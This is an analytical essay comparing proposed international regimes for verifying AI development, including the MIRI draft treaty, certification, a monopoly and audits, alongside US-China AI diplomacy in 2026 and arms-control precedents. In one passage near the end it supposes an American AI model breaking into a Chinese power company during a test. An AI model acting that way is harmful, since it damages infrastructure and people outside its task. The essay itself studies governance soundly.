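No international body can yet inspect an AI company's training runs, but researchers and companies have proposed several such bodies. In November 2025, Aaron Scher and three colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group, published the most detailed design, a draft titled *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They fear that artificial superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every mental task, could cause human extinction. They want governments to halt work towards it, possibly for decades.

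### What the MIRI draft would control

The MIRI draft sets its limits by amount of computation:

- It bans any training run above 10^24 FLOP. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in August 2025, had already taken about three times as much.
- It bans further training above 10^23 FLOP on models that predate the agreement.
- Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need approval in advance. The developer must show inspectors its code and data, and may use only techniques on an approved list.

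The agreement would also cover any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Within 120 days each country would have to find these clusters, register them and gather them in declared facilities. Large data centres could stay where they were. A university with 50 chips might have to move them to a bigger site and use them remotely, though it would still own them.

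Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s running fast, low-precision arithmetic would need about two years to reach 10^24 FLOP but only a week to reach 10^22. Owners of small unregistered clusters could therefore carry out runs that are supposed to need approval. The deadline also looks too short, because under the draft's timetable governments would not register clusters near the 16-chip limit until the second year.

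A compute limit becomes less effective as training methods improve, so the draft would ban research that makes general AI cheaper to train or allows training outside monitored sites. American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, track where they worked and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, few enough to follow. But they admit that a handful of people trying a different approach on ordinary computers might escape notice. For a suspicious government, the research ban is the weakest part of the draft, because inspectors have no way to count ideas as they do chips.

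### Who could stop an inspection

An Executive Council, initially just the United States and China, would run the agreement by consensus. A technical body would keep the chip register and propose changes to the limits. Its director-general could make urgent changes at once, but they would lapse after 30 days without the council's approval, and either government could veto them. Other countries could join the agreement but could not vote on amendments.

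An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, relied on a more centralised authority. The November draft leaves most verification to the United States and China, whose intelligence agencies would each reach their own conclusions. The technical body would have to give both governments everything it learned. This is a sensible response to distrust, since neither government would have to take an international official's word for anything. But many of the inspectors would openly work for a rival government, which Iraq accused UNSCOM's inspectors of doing.

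Inspectors from both China and the United States must approve each monitored training run in writing, so either country could stop the other's lawful runs. A challenge inspection, used when cheating is suspected, also needs the consent of both governments, so either could block a search of its own territory.

Scher and colleagues say they modelled these inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but MIRI's voting rule makes an inspection easy to block, whereas the convention makes it very hard. The rule is closer to the veto over each inspection that the Soviet Union demanded in 1959. A government that suspected its rival of cheating could halt work at the rival's declared data centres but could not insist on searching a hidden one.

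An annual quota of inspections that each side could order without the other's consent would help, as it nearly did in the test ban talks. The draft already caps challenge inspections at 20 a year in each country, and the quota could come out of those 20.

With consent, the procedure would be quick. An accused country would have five days to explain itself, and 24 hours after the council's decision to open the site. Using the same low-precision arithmetic, a hidden site with 10,000 H100s could reach 10^24 FLOP in little more than a day, before inspectors arrived, but would need about four months to reach 10^26. Inspectors could therefore stop a large violation if someone noticed it early.

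### Enforcement by force

After a breach, the council could demand closer monitoring, make the violator give up chips or call for sanctions. These decisions would also need consensus, so either the United States or China could block them.

The draft therefore lets any member act alone if it has credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence. The member may take "Protective Actions", which include sabotaging computers, seizing chips and bombing data centres. Except in an emergency, these are meant as a last resort after measures such as sanctions. The attacker must announce what it is targeting and what would make it stop, and the other members promise not to retaliate. The council then reviews the attack, but under the consensus rule an attacker with a council seat could block a finding against itself.

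The threat of an air strike removes the problem that a Security Council veto can block any response. It might well deter a small country. It is much less credible between the United States and China, because both have nuclear weapons and neither could count on the other to accept a strike without retaliating. The chance that anyone acts on a finding, r in the earlier arithmetic, would therefore remain low in the cases that matter most.

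The right to attack also makes the chip register more dangerous to those who fill it in. Scher and colleagues count it as an advantage that chips in known places are easier to disable, but a Chinese or American general would see the register as a list of targets, as Soviet leaders saw the surveys proposed in 1946. The largest data centres are already visible from space, so the extra risk falls mainly on smaller and military sites. The draft allows lighter checks at sensitive sites, but this would make them good places to hide a training run.

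Under the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, a country could leave on 12 months' notice, but would first have to hand over or disable its large clusters of AI chips and its machines for making advanced chips. Other members could still attack it after it left. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty doesn't require departing countries to give up nuclear plants, so North Korea could keep its plants when it left. But a superpower that had decided to leave the AI agreement would be unlikely to surrender its chips first. Scher and colleagues mention stronger safeguards that they left out of the draft, such as letting governments install kill switches in each other's data centres, or moving data centres to third countries that could confiscate them.

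### Certifying countries instead of companies

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would check whether each country's laws and regulators met agreed minimum standards, and certify the countries that did. Foreign inspectors would mostly stay out of AI companies. The proposal draws on civil aviation, where an international organisation audits governments' oversight of airlines, and on the international body that assesses countries' controls on money laundering.

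Members would ban imports of goods made with AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell those countries advanced chips. A country might also have to write these bans into its own law to keep its certificate. The penalty would then be automatic, and governments would have to act together to prevent it rather than to impose it, the same arrangement that made snapback work against Iran.

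This design protects company secrets well, because only the national regulator needs to see them. It does much less to reassure a government that distrusts its rival. The United States would have to believe that Chinese regulators would report a company their own government favoured, and China would have to believe the same of American regulators. The threat of losing access to foreign markets would put pressure on a small country, but governments would hesitate to ban everything made with Chinese or American AI, because the ban would hurt their own economies.

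The scheme also leaves out AI that a state builds for its army or intelligence services. Trager and colleagues reply that private companies do most of the advanced work and that military agreements will take longer, so civilian rules could serve as a trial. That was a reasonable starting point in 2023, but if a government took over a leading company's project for military use, the regime would no longer cover it just when rivals had most reason to worry.

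### One international developer

In *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) revive a more radical idea from the 1940s, an international monopoly. Only a single international project would be allowed to develop the most advanced AI. They think monitoring would be less invasive than checking many national projects, though the monopoly might erode national sovereignty. The reasoning is the same as for the Atomic Development Authority. If all large training runs outside the monopoly are illegal, inspectors only have to find them, not work out what they are for.

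If a single international project had a monopoly on advanced AI, the United States and China would continue their rivalry inside it. Each would want a say over what the project built and who could use it, and each would want its own people on the staff to check that the other was not secretly taking control. Those people could also steal the model. Copying it would be easier than seizing the nuclear plants planned in 1946, although running it for many users would still take a lot of chips.

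Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that it is too early to tell whether a monopoly, a verification agreement or a system for stopping the technology's spread is most feasible.

### Audits and a power to slow development

Other proposals rely on audits. In November 2026, the legal scholars Martin and Kelly argued in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that mutual restraint is the rational choice for both the United States and China. Their second article, *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argued that governments can constrain how companies develop and release advanced AI with limits that independent auditors can check. Like the case for restraint in *The Manhattan Trap*, theirs may not persuade a government that expects to win the race and control the result. Rivals would also have to agree on what makes an auditor independent, and China would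 be unlikely to accept a firm hired by an American company.

*New AI safety treaty paper out* proposes requiring audits of models, information security and company governance for AI development above a compute threshold. An international network of AI safety institutes could pause development if it found the risks unacceptable, which is more power than the IAEA has. But most such institutes belong to governments, so a group that included rivals of the United States might order an American company to stop.

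OpenAI has supported an international body for longer than most companies. In spring 2023 three of its founders proposed an "IAEA" for superintelligence, as Klein and Patrick (2024) recount. Between May and July 2026 the company called for a body able to slow development and for a US-led forum. These calls do not specify who could order a slowdown, how many votes it would take or what would happen to a country that ignored it. China would also have reason to doubt that a US-led forum would slow American companies. It might suspect OpenAI's motives too, since a slowdown can protect a company that is already ahead.

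*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) proposes combining an inspection agency with an agreement on chips that is modelled on the NPT and builds on existing export controls. China would have similar doubts about these proposals, because it is the main target of those controls and might see the agreement as a way to make them permanent.

The three designs that differ most compare as follows:

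| | MIRI draft | Certification | Monopoly |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is controlled | Large training runs, chips, chip factories and some research | Civilian AI | All of the most advanced development |
| What inspectors may do | Monitor declared chips constantly and search suspected sites | Assess national regulators | Look for projects outside the monopoly |
| Who can block them | The United States or China | Mainly the host country, which controls access to its companies | Depends on how members share control |
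| What comes first | Finding and registering chips | Agreeing on minimum standards | Moving the leading projects into the monopoly |
| What follows a breach | Sanctions, then sabotage or attack | Loss of trade in AI products and chips | Depends on members' willingness to act |

### Why either side may prefer to wait

A freeze keeps everyone where they are, so its timing determines who stays ahead. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If this lead were shrinking by two months a year, a freeze now would preserve a six-month lead and a freeze next year only a four-month one, so China would gain by prolonging the talks. If the lead were growing, the United States would gain by prolonging them. Unless the gap stays constant, one side can expect a better deal later, though both may lose if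 AI becomes dangerous in the meantime.

Missile negotiators could deal with unequal forces by requiring both sides to cut to the same ceiling. This is harder with AI, because nobody can prove that a country has deleted every copy of a model. Under the MIRI draft, American companies could keep using their best existing models, while Chinese developers could not train new ones to match them. Scher and colleagues list the loss of the American lead among the plan's drawbacks, but Chinese officials could conclude that the plan would make that lead permanent.

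Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, thinks China will never accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. He argues that the United States must be ready to threaten "throttling" to get a mutual agreement. Pressure might get China to negotiate, but it would also give China a reason to build up its own chip industry before signing, which would make later inspections harder.

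The order of steps causes a second problem. Inspectors cannot check what chips are doing until they know where the chips are, so the register has to come before the limits. Each government would have to reveal its computing power before it knew whether the other would accept any limits. China would also have to decide what to do about smuggled chips. By the MIRI estimate, smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into the country. Declaring them would expose the smuggling routes, while hiding them would break the agreement on the first day. An amnesty for smuggled chips would probably serve the United States better than a chance to punish the smugglers.

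Both governments could limit their exposure by registering chips in steps. Under the MIRI timetable, they would declare clusters above 10,000 H100s on the first day, clusters of about 1,000 by day 10 and clusters of about 100 by day 100. The first step would reveal little, since satellites can already detect most of the large sites. Either side could stop if the other's list looked false. But Scher and colleagues acknowledge that registering in steps would give a government that cheats more time to hide its smaller clusters.

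They also sketch a slower path to the full agreement, as an illustration rather than a recommendation. The United States and China would first issue a joint declaration, including a promise not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals and similar targets. The two countries would then exchange confidential lists of their major AI systems and data centres every year, and warn each other before large training runs. They would negotiate limits and test ways to check them only after these steps.

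Some researchers would start inside the United States. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes that companies report how much computing power they use for improving AI, for safety research and for serving customers, and that outside auditors check the figures. Lifland argues that nearly every other limit depends on such reports, because the obvious way to cheat is to do forbidden work on unmonitored chips. The reports would let auditors practise before a rival state's security depended on the audits, though they would not restrain anyone.

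*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026) suggests that domestic limits could come first and later grow into an international agreement. It argues that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, which would have weaker American models to learn from and weaker methods to steal. If so, the United States would lose less by going first than the six-month estimate implies. How much less depends on how heavily Chinese developers rely on American work, and outsiders can only guess at that. China might also see no need to sign an agreement if the United States was already holding back.

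### Compensating the side that is behind

A government that gives up the chance to catch up in AI will want something in return. An essay in Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, points out that AI models are unusual things to trade because a country can share a model and still keep it, and making the copy costs almost nothing. The United States could give China a copy of a new model, and China could do the same for the United States.

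Sharing new models would directly reduce the reward for racing. The gain from cheating, G in the deterrence calculation, is largest when a new model gives one country an advantage its rival cannot match. If both countries receive every new model, most of that advantage disappears. But the company that built the model would still lose sales, and its government would lose a military advantage. Each side would also suspect the other of sharing its second-best model and keeping the best one secret, so inspectors would have to search for undeclared models as well as undeclared chips.

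The giver also cannot take back a shared copy of a model, just as it could not take back the oil that North Korea received in the 1990s. It could instead let the other country use the model over the internet, and cut off access after a violation. That would protect the giver, but the receiver would fear losing access in any quarrel. A compromise might be to share copies of older models and give online access to newer ones.

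The MIRI draft relies on other rewards. Members could buy AI chips and use them under supervision, while non-members would normally get none. Governments could also buy chips from owners who did not want to move them to the monitored sites, or offer cheap electricity there. These terms might satisfy a university or a country with little AI of its own, but they offer China little it does not already have.

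The international body proposed by Trager and colleagues would give poorer countries access to safe AI technologies and would monitor companies for any government that lacked the staff to do so. This is probably the better offer for countries that use AI but do not build the most advanced models.

### Whether nuclear control is the wrong model

Many of these proposals borrow from nuclear treaties. Critics think the comparison is misleading, most often because AI has far more uses than nuclear technology. *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026), a Lawfare essay, notes that countries are investing so heavily in AI because it could greatly increase their power. The essay calls AI disarmament a "nonstarter" because countries would have to give up cures, inventions and immense wealth.

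The MIRI draft would let people keep using existing models and build specialised systems for medicine or driving, and its defenders can point out that nuclear treaties similarly allow power stations. The comparison is only partly convincing, because a country that promises not to build bombs can still have all the nuclear electricity it wants, while a ban on larger general models would forbid the product that AI companies most want to build.

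In the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence*, Scher concedes that the market for AI is much larger than the market for nuclear technology, but he sees another difference that makes restraint easier. Nuclear weapons give their owner an advantage over its enemies, whereas a superintelligence that nobody could control would kill its makers too. A government that believed this would have little reason to cheat, but it would still need inspectors if it thought its rival disagreed.

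Critics also point out that private companies build most AI. Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026), in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age*, warn that the leading laboratories can change global security faster than governments can write rules. Private ownership is manageable, since the OPCW inspects private chemical plants and, as Scher and colleagues note, the US government keeps two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear power plant. Speed is harder to deal with. The MIRI draft would let its director-general change limits immediately to keep up, but a single veto could undo the change.

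A more serious objection is that anyone can copy a finished model. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the draft's 10^24 limit, and had released many of them to the public. No inspector can recall those copies, so the draft only limits further training. That is enough as long as nobody can do serious harm by running the existing models, but the longer governments wait, the more capable those models will be. In August 2025 Scher and colleagues thought the existing models could not do much to help build superintelligence, and warned that monitoring would become harder if that changed. By July 2026 more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies had signed a letter asking the US government to support ways to pace "automated AI development".

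Emery-Xu and colleagues raise a historical objection to every design. They find no clear case in which major powers restricted the development of a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. The superpowers limited their missiles, but each kept thousands of nuclear warheads.

Much of the dispute depends on which nuclear agreement people have in mind. The IAEA mainly inspects countries that have renounced nuclear weapons, so it is a poor model for reassuring the United States and China about each other. The missile treaties between Washington and Moscow are a better model, and the MIRI draft follows them by having the two main rivals check each other. But those treaties bound only the countries that signed them, while the MIRI council would also decide who else could buy the machines that make advanced chips. This comes close to the "AI cartel" that Kreps and colleagues discuss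 as an alternative to traditional arms control. India or France might accept such an arrangement to prevent a catastrophe, but they would have to trust two governments whose decisions they could not vote on.

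## Whether the United States and China would accept inspection

Neither the United States nor China has offered to let foreign inspectors into its AI data centres. The two governments began talking about the dangers of AI in 2026. By late November they had agreed to hold a regular dialogue and to warn each other about incidents, and an American official said they had also agreed to keep people involved in major military decisions. These agreements do not limit what either country may train or give anyone a right to check.

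### From Beijing to Shenzhen

President Donald Trump visited President Xi Jinping in Beijing in May 2026, and the two governments then agreed to hold official talks on AI, according to the Chinese news site Ifeng's *美财长大放厥词* (2026). The visit was friendlier than wider relations between the two countries. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) reported that 48 hours before Trump landed, American prosecutors had unsealed charges accusing a Californian mayor of acting as an illegal agent of China. In June the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, who helps run American AI policy, said that the biggest risk in AI was China getting ahead, and that China was willing to talk because the United States was in the lead.

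Bessent proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September. The two sides kept chip export controls out of the talks, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026). China's commerce ministry counted the talks as the first AI dialogue between the two countries and placed them within their regular trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

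Xi made a state visit to Washington later that week. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) announced that the visit had resulted in a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with another round in November, and a channel for communicating about incidents. The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI. Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026) reported that both leaders had agreed to use that name, but the Chinese government's text, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), still used "AI".

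The White House did not say what would count as an incident. Neither government had publicly explained who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported. He made no commitment to slow development. Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, at a summit of Pacific economies in Shenzhen. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported that Bessent told CNBC the next day that the two leaders had agreed that neither country should launch a major military operation without human involvement. In November 2024 Xi and Joe Biden, Trump's predecessor,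 had made a narrower statement, affirming that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

The Chinese account is vaguer. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026) reports that Xi called for coordination against AI's security risks and for keeping AI under human control, while Trump called for cooperation on superintelligence. It mentions no military agreement, session of the dialogue or verification arrangement. The two leaders expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

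### What each government says about international control

The American government objects to international control in principle. Stan reported that Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, supported talks with China in September but warned that "international dialogue cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Kratsios also rejected any "globalist scheme of control". Trump repeated in Shenzhen that the United States opposed global rules that could stifle AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

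A treaty between two countries would not have to create a global authority. Ronald Reagan's government disliked the United Nations, yet it negotiated the 1987 missile treaty, under which American and Soviet inspectors visited each other's bases. Kratsios's words do not rule out a similar treaty. Trump's own reservation is a bigger obstacle. In September he said he was reluctant to add guardrails in case they made the United States lose its lead, and that objection applies to a treaty with China as much as to a world body.

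American law would also have to change. An executive order of June 2026 asks developers to give the government up to 30 days' access to their most advanced models before release, but participation is voluntary and the order explicitly does not create a licensing system, as Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) explain in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. The US government would have trouble promising Chinese officials access to companies that don't have to admit American officials. Congress could pass the necessary law, as it did for chemical inspections in 1998. But that law lets the president refuse an inspection that may threaten national security, an exception the Chemical Weapons Convention doesn't contain. Congress would probably want the same exception for AI.

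China's officials speak much more warmly of international governance. On 28 September the foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said that the United Nations should be the main channel for it and that China was willing to keep talking to the United States (Peng 2026, *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue*). China's Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi announced in October 2023, supports UN discussions on an international institution to govern AI. It also opposes exclusive groups that obstruct other countries' development of AI, and "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the supply chain, a phrase obviously aimed at American chip controls.

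China is also setting up its own body, the World AI Cooperation Organization, which Premier Li Qiang proposed in July 2025. Tanner and colleagues report that a year later, 29 countries had signed the agreement to establish it. Chinese officials plan to base it in Shanghai and describe it as a platform for cooperation on innovation. This may attract countries that want access to AI, but such a platform is very different from an inspectorate. The United States has meanwhile gathered 24 signatories, including the European Union, into Pax Silica, a group that aims to secure supplies of chips and minerals.

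China also risks little by supporting UN governance while the United States is certain to refuse it, much as Gromyko could safely offer to ban atomic bombs in 1946. Its willingness to discuss inspections of specific sites with the United States alone would be a better test of its intentions. China lets OPCW inspectors visit its chemical plants, as the United States does, but it has long declined to join American and Russian limits on nuclear weapons, arguing that its arsenal is much smaller. It could make the same argument about chips.

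### What American developers have offered

Some of the companies inspectors would visit are more willing than their government to accept inspection. In June 2026 Anthropic said it would expect to slow down if other developers verifiably did the same. By July more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies had signed the *Pacing the Frontier* statement, and in September leaders of several large companies publicly backed slowing down. OpenAI has also called for an international body that could slow development.

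The word "verifiably" is important in Anthropic's position because if every company will slow down only once it can see that the others have, none will slow down until someone can check. American companies could start with the audits of computing power that Lifland proposes, but they would learn nothing about Chinese developers from those audits or from a promise by an American chief executive.

Still, this pressure weakens one common reason for expecting the United States to refuse. In 2001 American officials cited the risk to companies' secrets when they rejected the biological weapons protocol. That argument would be harder to make if the companies with the most valuable secrets were asking for verification.

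### Which kinds of distrust inspectors could relieve

Better inspection would help with some of the two governments' fears and do almost nothing for others.

| Reason for distrust | What verification could do | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Secret training runs | Show that known data centres keep to the limits | Hidden sites and small runs |
| Espionage | Keep models and trade secrets out of inspectors' reports | Lists of sites that an enemy could attack |
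| Export controls and the chip gap | Show where chips are and what they are doing | The American wish to stay ahead |
| Fear of a frozen lead | Show that neither side is secretly advancing | The lead itself |
| Military use | Very little | Nearly all of it |
| Leniency towards a country's own companies | Expose a violation that a national regulator ignored | Doubt that anyone would punish it |

Espionage is the fear that technical work could reduce most. A device that gives inspectors only hashes or a pass-or-fail result protects a model far better than an inspector's promise of secrecy, and Chinese and Western researchers already publish together on such methods. But American officials also worry about agents and hackers who operate outside inspections, and the device would not protect against them. Bessent has also alleged that Chinese models played a part in cyberattacks. Confirming that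 a Chinese company had trained a model lawfully would not show inspectors how people later used it.

The gap in computing power is a harder problem, because even perfect inspection would only confirm it to both sides without making China any safer. The UN's scientific panel on AI estimated that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%, according to Tanner and colleagues. If both countries accepted the same limit on training runs and the agreement then collapsed, each could put all of that computing power into one run above the limit. A run that took the United States ten days would take China 50. To equalize these breakout times, the United States would have to switch off four fifths of its machines.

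American export controls are meant to preserve that gap. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened them again, including for data centres outside China where Chinese companies rent chips. If Washington mainly feared what Chinese developers would do with the chips, it could sell them on condition that they stayed at monitored sites. But Bessent argues that keeping ahead is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, and monitoring would not satisfy a government that wants its rival to have fewer chips. An offer to sell chips may also be becoming less attractive to China. Nvidia's H200 is the best chip that China can buy under licence, and Bessent said Chinese companies had ordered few of them while they tried to develop their own.

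Inspection is also harder when companies rent chips in third countries. If a Chinese company trains a model on American chips in Malaysia, neither the Chinese nor the American government can admit inspectors to the building. A treaty between the two would cover only part of what their companies do unless the host countries joined it, and those countries would want some say in the rules.

The military principle from Shenzhen is almost impossible to verify. An officer who studies a target for an hour and one who approves a machine's list in two seconds are both "involved", and an outside observer could not tell the difference from the strike. Inspectors would need to see each army's software and approval records, which neither government would show the other. The agreement may still influence how each army writes its rules, but neither side can rely on it as evidence of what the other is doing.

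Foreign inspectors could remove some of the doubt about favouritism, because they would not rely on a regulator in Beijing or Washington to report its own country's leading company. But they could not make either government punish its company. In the earlier arithmetic, they would raise p, the chance of detection, but not r, the chance that somebody acts.

### Whether an incident channel could grow into inspection

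Several inspection arrangements began with much smaller steps, though others never developed.

| First step | What came later | Time between them |
|---|---|---|
| Hotline between Washington and Moscow, 1963 | Message centres that carried inspection notices under the INF Treaty, 1988 | 25 years |
| Advance notice of large military exercises in Europe, 1975 | Inspections of exercises that the host could not refuse, agreed in 1986 | 11 years |
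| IAEA safeguards on small reactors, 1961 | A model agreement covering all of a state's nuclear material, 1971 | 10 years |
| Voluntary reports by members of the biological weapons treaty, 1987 | No inspectorate by 2026 | 39 years so far |

The hotline is the precedent most like the AI incident channel, but it gives the least support for inspection. It let leaders send messages in a crisis. Later links of the same kind helped to run the missile treaty by carrying notices of inspections, but negotiators had agreed on those inspections elsewhere.

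The European case is more encouraging. Under the Helsinki agreement of 1975, governments promised to give 21 days' notice of exercises involving more than 25,000 troops, and could invite foreign observers. In Stockholm in 1986 they lowered the threshold to 13,000 troops, doubled the notice to 42 days and accepted up to three inspections a year on their own territory, with no right of refusal. This was the first time the Soviet Union had agreed to such inspections on its soil. American officers inspected a Soviet exercise the following summer.

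Notices of exercises could develop in this way because they had a fixed trigger. If a government moved 30,000 troops unannounced, its neighbours would probably detect the move, and the failure to give notice would itself be a breach. An incident channel has no such trigger, because its users choose when to send a warning, and silence could mean either that nothing has happened or that somebody is hiding an incident. The United States and China would come closer to the European model if they gave notice of every training run above an agreed size, a step that Scher and colleagues include in their slower path to a treaty. Each could then compare the other's notices with what its own satellites showed at the largest data centres.

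A real incident might also push the two governments towards verification. Suppose an American model breaks into a Chinese power company during a test, and Washington uses the channel to explain that it was an accident. Beijing would want proof that nobody had ordered the attack. The AI developer's logs could provide some proof, and hashes recorded before the attack would show that nobody had rewritten them. Beijing might then ask for such records in every case, and later for the right to check them on site. But the two governments would be deeply suspicious of each other at that point, which could defeat any of these requests, and Washington could find it easier to say nothing.

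Past contacts between the two countries have broken down when they were needed. China cancelled several military talks after the speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan in August 2022. In February 2023 its defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. In July 2024 China suspended nuclear arms control talks over American weapons sales to Taiwan. Disputes could disrupt the AI dialogue in the same way. Its first session was part of trade talks, and analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expect the new chip controls and an unfinished tariff deal to strain relations.

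An incident channel could also take too long to grow into inspection. Helsinki and Stockholm were 11 years apart. If the computation needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, it falls by a factor of about 177,000 over 11 years, and a model that needs 32,000 chips today would then need less than one. Inspectors could no longer detect such a model by counting chips.

### Fear of losing and hope of winning

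Sceptics can point to both governments' actions as well as their statements. The United States rejects international control, relies on voluntary cooperation at home and keeps tightening its controls on chips. China supports governance in general, but its developers are trying to catch up, and an accurate inventory would reveal how far behind they are. The two sides left export controls out of September's talks on AI incidents, although chips are the one thing inspectors could easily count. Each government can continue the dialogue for years and take credit for acting responsibly without ever deciding whether to admit inspectors. Sceptics need not assume bad faith, because a government may sincerely fear AI but fear its rival more.

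The strongest argument for hope is that governments have quickly abandoned firm refusals of inspection before. Khrushchev dismissed inspectors as spies in 1961, and Soviet leaders held roughly that view for another two decades. Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in March 1985, and by the summer of 1988 American inspectors were living outside a Soviet missile factory. Most of the 11 years between the Helsinki Final Act of 1975 and the Stockholm Document of 1986 were spent waiting for a leader who wanted an agreement. Trump and Xi have met three times in 2026, and both now say that people must stay in control of AI. Neither can be sure that the other's companies will keep it under control, so each has a reason to want a way to check.

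How far apart these readings are depends on what the two governments think they would gain from racing. In September Bessent said that "nothing else would matter" if China won, as Gonzalez (2026) reported in *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*. This sounds like a refusal of any restraint, but it could also be a reason to demand very good inspection. Take the example from *The Manhattan Trap*, in which even a one in nine chance of the rival's restraint was nearly enough, and change only the value of being left behind, from 0 to −100. Let q be the chance that the rival holds back. Restraint is better when

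10q − 100(1 − q) > 2q + (1 − q)

which requires q to be above about 93%. A government with these fears could still sign a treaty, but only if its inspectors could make it almost certain that the other side was complying.

Suppose instead that racing alone is worth 100, because the winner expects to control the technology and dominate its rival. Restraint is then worth less than racing even when q is 100%, so the quality of the inspectors makes no difference. Only a change in the payoffs could help, such as a heavy penalty for cheating or evidence that the winner could not control what it had built.

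Bessent's speeches fit both cases because he warns about losing and insists on staying ahead. Chinese leaders have said less about what they would do with a lead. On present evidence, the sceptics are right about the current governments, and an agreement to admit inspectors in the next year or two looks unlikely. Advance notice of large training runs is a more realistic request. It would reveal little that the other side could not already see by satellite, and it would give both governments something specific to check.
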